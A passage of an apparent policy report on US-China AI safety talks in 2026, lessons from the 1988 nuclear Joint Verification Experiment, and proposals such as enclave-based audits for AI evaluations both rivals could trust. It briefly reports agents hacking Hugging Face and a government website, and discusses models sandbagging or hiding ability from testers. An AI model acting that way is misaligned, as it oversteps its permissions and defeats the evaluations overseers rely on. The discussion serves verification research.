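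The same few people take part in many of these projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests. Three statements signed by Bengio and Yao, for example, wouldn't count as independent opinions. Bengio and Yao also have no authority over release decisions, and good relations with them don't give a Chinese scientist access to the American government's classified tests.

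### The official dialogue in 2026

American and Chinese diplomats had met for an official AI dialogue before, in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". That reasoning gives Washington a diplomatic motive to publish tests in which Chinese models trail, and Beijing another reason to distrust those tests.

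Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the governments did not formalise the dialogue in May. A hopeful assessment from Fudan University (2026) held that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would bring.

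The first session took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to China's state broadcaster. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

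China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Under that arrangement, the officials discussing AI have real authority and are used to making deals. But neither Bessent nor He specializes in testing models, and negotiators who are also discussing tariffs may be tempted to bargain over safety findings.

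Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI.

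| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
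| Testing before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The texts are nearly translations of each other, except in what they call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list of the outcomes doesn't use the term. The difference hardly matters in itself, but the two governments evidently left the meeting with different accounts of a simple point.

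On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in the next round of talks, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list checks before release. The omission is only weak evidence that China objects to them, because the summary dates from September and the White House's passage on the dialogue did not list them either. But the omission does mean testing was on the American agenda before China had publicly agreed to discuss it.

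### Whether the November session took place

It is unclear whether the governments held the session they had promised for November. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, Mao referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, according to Beijing Daily. The governments had not announced a separate date by 17 November.

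Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump had called for cooperation. According to EconoTimes, the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump publicly opposed global rules that could stifle the technology.

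Bessent claimed a firmer result after returning to Washington, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments confirm this in writing, it would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither country would have to believe the other's evaluations, because a military can keep a person in charge of a weapon without knowing how a foreign model scored.

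Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. There is no known public record of a separate session, and neither side has published an exchange of test methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the talks should attempt

Bessent's proposal to compare testing methods is modest because the two sides could do it without revealing any model's results. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thought cooperation might start with sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even that. For example, American testers could explain how they remove a model's refusals before measuring its hacking ability, and Chinese testers could explain how they disguise a test as routine work. Each side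 could then better judge the other's reports.

Good testing methods can also help a rival build better models, because a benchmark that shows where an agent fails also shows its developer what to fix. This is a real objection to sharing unpublished hacking tasks, but a much weaker one to discussing basic questions such as how many attempts to allow or how to report uncertainty, which allied testers have already discussed in public reports.

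Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre preferred to start with incident alerts. Sun told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. It would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the related argument that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

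Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that an alert system would be easy to set up but doubted that the two governments would use it well, and thought that leaving out companies was a serious gap. Even with a fast line between the two capitals, if an agent escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou, the company's engineers would probably know first, and they might spend a day deciding whether to tell their own government.

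Others want the two countries to limit AI development itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would need cooperation between the United States and China, while warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. MIRI has gone further and drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Limits like these require far more from evaluations than an alert system does. A government that pauses its own companies needs to know that its rival's companies have paused too, and it could fall behind if it relied on a false report.

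The responses to Amodei show that such limits are far off. Trump called fears of this kind a conspiracy to help China, and Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. These claims about whom the proposal would favour can't both be right, but each side could use its suspicion to avoid discussing the evidence.

Each government could instead act at home without a joint agreement. China has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The United States has its voluntary testing framework. Acting separately suits a president who rejects global rules, and neither government has to accept the other's measurements first. But as with China's response to Mythos, it is more likely to produce defensive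 repairs than restraint that requires sacrifice.

For now, comparing testing methods and building an alert system look like the most realistic aims. Comparing methods would also help officials interpret an alert about one of the other side's models, because they would already have discussed how that side tests them.

### Whether the other side would believe an alert

Neither government has published what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

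Two recent incidents show how hard it will be to write criteria for when one government should alert the other. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers in China and elsewhere share open models. It is unclear whether Washington should have alerted Beijing to either incident. The first did not directly affect the US or Chinese government. The second might have exposed Chinese companies, but whether it threatened China's national security depends on what the agents could have changed.

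Governments have written such criteria for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish workers detected the radiation. A convention adopted that September requires a state to notify others of the time, place and nature of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for their safety. The United States and China both belong to the convention. An AI version could also set its threshold by the effect on the other country, such as an AI agent gaining control of a computer there, which would avoid any argument over what a model's abilities mean.

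However, a runaway AI agent is harder to recognise than radiation. Swedish instruments could show that a reactor had leaked, but a Chinese power company that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether an American agency sent it. If Washington sent an alert, it would also have to persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident.

The channel is meant for incidents involving the sender's own models. An alert is therefore usually credible, because the sender is admitting, against its own interest, that an American or Chinese company lost control of its system. The exception is an alert that could excuse a deliberate attack, since a government caught in one would have every reason to blame a runaway model.

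The timing of an alert could help Chinese officials tell an honest warning from an excuse. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that an intrusion by an American model is accidental (all figures in this example are invented). If China has already discovered the intrusion, Washington might send an alert in 80% of accidental cases and 40% of deliberate ones. An alert should then raise the officials' estimate from 20% to only about 33%. Before China has discovered the intrusion, Washington might send an alert in 50% of accidental cases but only 2% of deliberate ones, because a warning would ruin the operation. An early alert should therefore raise the estimate to about 86%.

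Fast alerts are therefore more believable, besides giving defenders more time. A rule that lets a government wait until it fully understands an incident would make its eventual warning less persuasive. The sender could strengthen an early alert by including the addresses the agent was using and instructions for blocking it, which Chinese engineers could check immediately. American officials may hesitate to send such details if they reveal an unrepaired flaw, and Chinese law restricts sending information about undisclosed flaws abroad.

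Contact also depends on the other side answering. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to its defence minister.

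## The Soviet–American nuclear test measurements of 1988

For more than a decade during the Cold War, American officials and scientists argued over whether Soviet nuclear tests were larger than a treaty allowed. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists bring instruments to their test sites and measure an explosion. Two years later both countries ratified the treaty.

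### A limit that each side measured from far away

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty. The treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of a few tests, but only after ratification. Without this data, American officials had to judge Soviet compliance from less accurate estimates, and senators then gave the inaccuracy as a reason not to ratify.

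In the meantime, each side monitored the other's tests from a distance. *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* describes a Soviet station at Borovoye that had recorded American tests from 10,000 kilometres away since 1960. Seismologists calculate an explosion's magnitude from the size of the first waves to arrive, called P waves. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times as large. They then convert the magnitude into kilotons using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield.

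The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why this caused a problem. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits seismic waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces larger waves in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

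### How a legal test could look like a violation

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site, with the yield in kilotons:

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a test exactly at the 150-kiloton legal limit in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who wrongly used the Nevada formula would subtract 3.92 from 6.08 and divide by 0.81 to get 2.67, the logarithm of roughly 465. The legal test would seem to be about three times the limit, and any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

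American seismologists had known of the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Seismologists therefore subtracted a correction from the magnitude before using the formula. With the two formulas above, the right correction for a 150-kiloton test is about 0.4.

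*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US Air Force, which ran the monitoring network, used too small a correction. In 1976 the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately. The following year the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

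| True yield in Kazakhstan | Nevada formula, no correction | Half correction (0.2) | Full correction (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 170 | 95 | 55 |
| 100 kilotons | 320 | 180 | 105 |
| 150 kilotons | 465 | 265 | 150 |

The government kept its own constants secret, so these figures only show the size of the effect, not the official estimates. With half the correction, any test above about 81 kilotons would have looked illegal. The panel's caution made analysts less likely to miss a violation and more likely to report a false one, as with the interested tester in the first section's example.

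The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating put the same explosions at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*.

### The charge of "likely" violations

The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty and argued that seismology was too inaccurate to verify compliance. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department official told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300.

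Van der Vink and Paine point out that random measurement error would be a poor basis for cheating. A 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both escape notice only about once in 1,600 attempts. But repeated measurements do not correct an error in the formula. If analysts apply only half the necessary correction, they will overestimate the yields on average, even across 200 tests.

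The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error would produce this result if both countries were testing up to the limit, since about half of all tests with yields of exactly 150 kilotons would measure slightly higher.

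Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also concluded from statistical studies that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Livermore designs American nuclear weapons and had little reason to favour restrictions on testing them, so its finding deserved extra weight.

The accusers could point to the largest explosions in Kazakhstan, which became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier ones had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it. But the Soviet Union might have stayed well below the limit at first, or moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. Choosing between these explanations with confidence required measuring a Soviet explosion of known yield.

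### The 1986 seismic stations

Private scientists gained access to the Soviet Union before the American government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. Researchers from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado set up the first on 9 July, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The agreement also called for similar stations near the American test site in Nevada.

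The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so at first there were no Soviet tests to record. Seismologists can still use earthquakes and ordinary explosives to learn how well rock transmits waves. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* quoted Jon Berger as "very pleased" with the amount of data.

The two sides also set off chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list three in Kazakhstan in September 1987. Two 9-ton charges produced magnitudes of about 3.1. The Semipalatinsk formula predicts 2.9 for that size and the Nevada formula 2.3, so the results fit the Semipalatinsk formula much better. The third charge, 20 tons, blew out and produced a magnitude of only 2.7. These explosions were thousands of times smaller than the disputed tests, and two were some distance from the test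 site, so they were a rough check at best.

The stations could not settle the argument about past tests, but they showed that Moscow would let Americans run instruments near its secret nuclear tests. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations. The White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from the Soviet Union.

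### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure a test's yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, so the working part gets shorter as the wave advances. Instruments record this length over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, and a formula based on earlier American tests converts the wave's speed into a yield.

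CORRTEX infers the yield from how the surrounding rock moves, although officials called it a direct measurement. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which data analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, 4.5 milliseconds of data gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a narrower 3.7-millisecond window gave 60. Analysts knew to use the narrower window because they had experience with similar rock.

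The administration estimated that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could be equally accurate if it were first calibrated with an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield was known independently. CORRTEX could measure that yield.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to design a joint experiment, with one nuclear explosion at each side's test site. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. Both teams would attend both explosions with their own equipment. In July the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk, according to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

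The first explosion, called Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, waited in the control room with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists and worried that the bomb might fizzle, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*. The American cables reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument Washington had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit.

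The two results were compatible, since 163 is about 16% higher than 140, well within CORRTEX's claimed margin of error. The State Department declared that the test had respected the limit. American officials thus allowed for measurement error in their own test, which they had often refused to do for Soviet tests.

The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used formulas they had derived beforehand to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons from its seismic waves. The uncorrected Nevada formula would have given a yield of about 360 kilotons for a test of that size.

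The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five earlier tests. American analysts could compare these yields with the seismic records of the same explosions and correct their formula. The American government refused to publish the Soviet figures, even though the Soviet government had reportedly given permission, so outside scientists could not repeat the whole comparison. In 1989 a Soviet journal gave them a partial substitute by publishing the yields of many past tests. For four of the more recent tests, good measurements from a seismic station in Norway agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

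### From the experiment to ratification

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990. It let each side inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, each side could also measure the shock wave on site and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the other country.

The lower thresholds made cheating much harder. To hide a 300-kiloton test, the Soviet Union would have had to muffle it to look like a test of about 35 kilotons. Secretly digging the huge cavity this required would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990).

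The committee also reported that better knowledge of Soviet geology, new methods of analysis and calibration with on-site measurements had lowered American estimates of the size of past Soviet tests. It could now rule out any major violation, but not a few slight ones, which it doubted would have served any military purpose. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December.

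The joint measurements narrowed the dispute without ending it. Americans could still disagree about whether a particular Soviet test had reached 155 kilotons, but they no longer had good grounds to claim that a test had reached 400.

### Whether politics had already settled the matter

Sceptics can argue that the experiment resulted from better relations and did little to improve them. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, halted Soviet testing for 18 months and let in American seismologists, all before any official joint measurement. Seismologists had also explained the error years earlier. On this view, the American government accepted the explanation in 1990 because it no longer wanted a dispute.

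Van der Vink and Paine argue more harshly that officials promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests. CORRTEX works only when the testing country announces an explosion and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests under a full ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Defense Department official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this limitation as an advantage, because they thought time spent on irrelevant monitoring methods would make it easier to resist demands for a ban.

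Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a ban and had run the 1986 stations, so he also had an interest in the outcome. Gaffney's account is more persuasive because he opposed a ban. President Reagan's statement on the day of the Semipalatinsk explosion (Reagan Library, 1988) also suggests that the administration had chosen its method in advance. Scientists could not yet have fully analysed the second test, but Reagan said the experiments had shown the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method".

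The protocol also had little practical use. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before ratification, so the Americans never used their new rights at a Soviet explosion.

Some participants valued the meetings more than the measurements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet weapons scientist, recalled that the step-by-step work had built trust between the two sides.

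The two governments clearly opened their test sites for political reasons, and politics may have been enough to secure ratification. But friendlier relations alone would not have given American analysts a corrected formula. Ulterior motives for choosing CORRTEX also do not make its readings wrong. The administration had insisted on the method, so it would have found the results hard to reject when they supported the seismologists.

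The Soviet government's willingness to take part was itself evidence that it had obeyed the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that calibration would improve estimates of past tests as well as future ones. A government that had repeatedly tested at 300 kilotons would therefore have given its accuser proof of the violations, while one that had complied had much less to lose. This difference in risk made the offer a signal of the kind Spence described.

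### Why both sides could believe the results

Both governments measured the same explosion with their own instruments, so neither had to rely on the other's reading. The methods used were also likely to fail in different ways. A CORRTEX estimate is wrong if engineers misjudge the distance to the bomb, and a seismic estimate if they misjudge how much energy the rock absorbs on the way to a distant station.

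If *n* methods with independent errors each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, combining them gives a factor of

*K*^(1/√*n*)

Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5, but combining them does not remove an error they all share, such as the missing correction for Nevada rock.

The measurements also revealed few secrets. Scientists can measure a bomb's yield to within about 10% by analysing radioactive debris, but they may need information about the bomb's design. A crushed cable or a distant seismometer mainly shows how much energy the bomb released, which was the quantity in dispute.

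Above all, the experiment measured how the rock at Semipalatinsk carried seismic waves, which would not change between tests. The Soviet Union therefore could not have spoiled the measurement by exploding an unusually small bomb. The cable would have recorded a lower yield and the seismometers smaller waves, but analysts could still have worked out how yield and wave size were related. They could then have applied that relationship to earlier explosions in the same kind of rock, including the ones that had caused the dispute.

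### What differs for AI

AI tests are easier to repeat than the nuclear tests of 1988, which destroyed the bombs being tested. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same test hundreds of times on identical copies of a model.

But copying also makes it harder to know which model a result applies to. In the kind of joint test some researchers now propose, a developer could submit one copy and go on training another. A little further training can also quickly change the copy that passed. A test of one model is therefore weak evidence about the developer's next one, whereas the calibration at Semipalatinsk applied to other explosions in the same rock.

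A developer could also train a model to underperform on certain questions, as in the sandbagging studies, and repeat the test privately until the score looked harmless. The Soviet Union could have used a small bomb in the joint experiment, but it could not have made a large bomb release less energy only when Americans were watching.

Large nuclear tests are also hard to hide. The Norwegian station detected a Soviet test of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Training a model produces no such signal, so a government that trusted every result from a joint AI test would still have to wonder about models its rival had not submitted.

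Physical laws connect a bomb's energy to the waves it sends through rock, and scientists can measure how a particular kind of rock affects those waves. AI evaluations differ most fundamentally in that no comparable law connects a model's score on a hacking test to the damage it could do, which also depends on the attacker and the target. A model that scores 60% is therefore not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30%.

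The American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The United States raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower, so the limit was not a scientific measure of danger. Negotiators could similarly set a maximum score for AI models on an agreed set of hacking tasks without agreeing exactly how dangerous that score was. But a developer could then train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its ability to do similar ones, whereas a bomb-maker can stay under 150 kilotons only by making a smaller explosion.

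## Proposals for AI tests that both sides could believe

The equivalent of the 1988 joint measurement for a closed AI model would let a rival test a company's most valuable secret, using questions the company may not see. Researchers have proposed several ways to arrange this, and a few organisations have tried one of them.

### What a sceptical rival would need to check

Suppose an American company tells Chinese officials that its new model solved only 6 of 200 hacking tasks (an invented result). The officials would want to know:

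- whether the company tested the model it actually uses, rather than a weaker copy
- whether it ran the agreed tasks and marked them correctly
- whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability
- whether the model, or the company that prepared it, held back
- whether the company reported all its results

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how the United States and China could check each other's evaluations. They thought researchers had nearly worked out, in theory, how to prove, without leaking either side's secrets, that the right model took a simple test. They were much less hopeful about proving that testers had drawn out a model's full ability. For sufficiently advanced AI, they wrote, this may be impossible when the model or its developer is trying to hide that ability.

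A company can also report selectively by testing many versions of one model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research on a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. A company that wanted to look harmless could publish only the worst result. Suppose it gives 27 versions a 100-task hacking test, and each version has a 50% chance of solving any task. The lowest score would typically be about 40, even though all the versions are equally dangerous.

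Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verification system is only about as likely to catch a violation as its least reliable part. For example, if officials would detect a swapped model 99% of the time but a hidden result only 20% of the time, a company that wants to cheat will hide results.

### Open-weight models and shared methods

Open-weight models avoid much of the difficulty, and American testers already run their own tests on Chinese ones. In a joint exercise, CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each test an American model and a Chinese one, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. They would first compare hashes, like those Anthropic published for its Mythos reports, to confirm they had identical copies. They would then agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and run the tests separately.

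Each laboratory should commit to its score before it sees the other's, so that neither can adjust its result. It could do this by attaching a long random string to the score, publishing a hash of the combination, and revealing the score and string later. Without the random string, if the score were a whole number from 0 to 200, the other laboratory could hash all 201 possibilities and see which one matches.

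This exercise would show that both laboratories had tested the same model and that neither had copied the other's answer. It would also help with elicitation, because each laboratory has a reason to find everything the rival country's model can do. If one laboratory's set-up solves 30 tasks and the other's solves 45, the model can solve at least 45. Both could also retrain the model or add noise to its parameters to look for hidden ability. The computing would be cheap. At the price UK AISI reported for GLM-5.2, ten full-length attempts at the institute's simulated network attack would cost about $460.

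The exercise would reveal nothing about Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models, or about the version of M4 that MiniMax did not release. A company's online service may also run a different version of a model from the one it released.

Governments can compare testing methods for closed models without exchanging scores. Much of the material is already public. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which excludes China, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), and Chinese testers can read it. They could also comment on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift until 22 February 2027.

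Sharing methods can help a reader tell whether two scores differ because one model is better or because one laboratory allowed ten attempts and the other allowed one, but it can't show whether a particular result is true.

### Testers from a third country or an international body

A neutral country could test a closed model and report to both governments. Singapore already brings some of the relevant organizations together. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations*, published by IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, lists Beijing-based Concordia AI and Japan's AI safety institute among the partners. But a regional exercise like this requires much less trust than a test of an unreleased model's hacking ability.

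Few countries have the staff and computers for such a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every joint exercise of the international network. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but did not run any models. A country that only designs tasks could help make a test fair, but China and the United States would still have to trust whoever ran it.

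A company could also mislead a neutral tester like Singapore by sending a weakened copy of its model, and Singapore would honestly report a low score. To prevent this, Singapore would need access to the company's records and to the model that customers use, and the company may be reluctant to give it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Countries would begin with joint evaluations, agree on safeguards, and later let the agency monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Belfield would allow advanced chips to go only to countries whose rules the agency had certified. That gives countries a strong reason to join, but it builds on American export controls, so China might see the agency as another way to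 enforce them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each run their own verification effort alongside a joint technical body. Neither government would then have to rely entirely on the joint body. Their intelligence agencies could pass on what they found, as countries did when they gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

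### Inspectors in an isolated facility

Baker and colleagues describe a small computing centre that both sides would guard. In an American test of a Chinese model, the Americans would supply, secure and operate the computers, so they could trust the result. The Chinese would control the outer room. They would watch the Americans work, search them on the way out, block radio signals, and limit how much data could leave.

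That last limit is effective because a score is much smaller than a model. A number from 0 to 200 takes eight bits, while the full weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model in the network's first exercise, take more than six trillion. If only a few hundred bits can leave the building, nobody can send out a useful part of the model, even if the computers contain a hidden back door. The Chinese would also have to keep or destroy the computers afterwards, since the weights had been on them.

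Inspectors in such a facility can change their prompts when the model gets stuck, retrain it on hacking tasks or examine its internals for signs of sandbagging. A fixed list of questions allows none of this, so the arrangement is better than most others at drawing out what the model can do. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to confirm that the developer brought the right model.

Inspectors also remember what they see, including any working attack the model produces. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two governments might eventually build an AI tester that both trust. Its memory, unlike a person's, could be wiped before anyone left the building. Both governments would first have to agree that the tester was competent and honest, which may be as hard as agreeing about the model being tested.

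### How a chip can vouch for a test

Some chips can run a program in a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with its key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its genuine chips, so outsiders can check the signature and learn exactly which program is running.

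Enclaves could protect the tester's questions as well as the developer's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements neglect the tester's privacy. If a laboratory sends its questions through a company's ordinary online service, the company can read them and may train its next model on them. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models.

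*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that uses enclaves to keep both sides' material secret. The version here applies it to an American company and a Chinese laboratory with 200 hacking questions.

1. The company publishes a hash of its model's weights, and the laboratory publishes a hash of its questions. Neither can now substitute something else without the other noticing.
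2. The two sides agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers. Each builds the program from the same source code and calculates its hash.
3. They start the program in an enclave, and each sends it a new random number. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash and the random numbers, which prove that the statement is not a recording of an earlier one. Both sides check that the hash matches their own.
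4. The company encrypts the weights and the laboratory encrypts the questions, using keys that only this enclave can undo.
5. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them, and stops if either hash differs from the published one.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases a score, say 31 out of 200, with a signed statement that ties the score to the three hashes. Both sides copy the statement into a public log.
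7. The enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

The laboratory never receives the weights, and the company never sees the questions. If the company later claims the score was 12, anyone can check the log.

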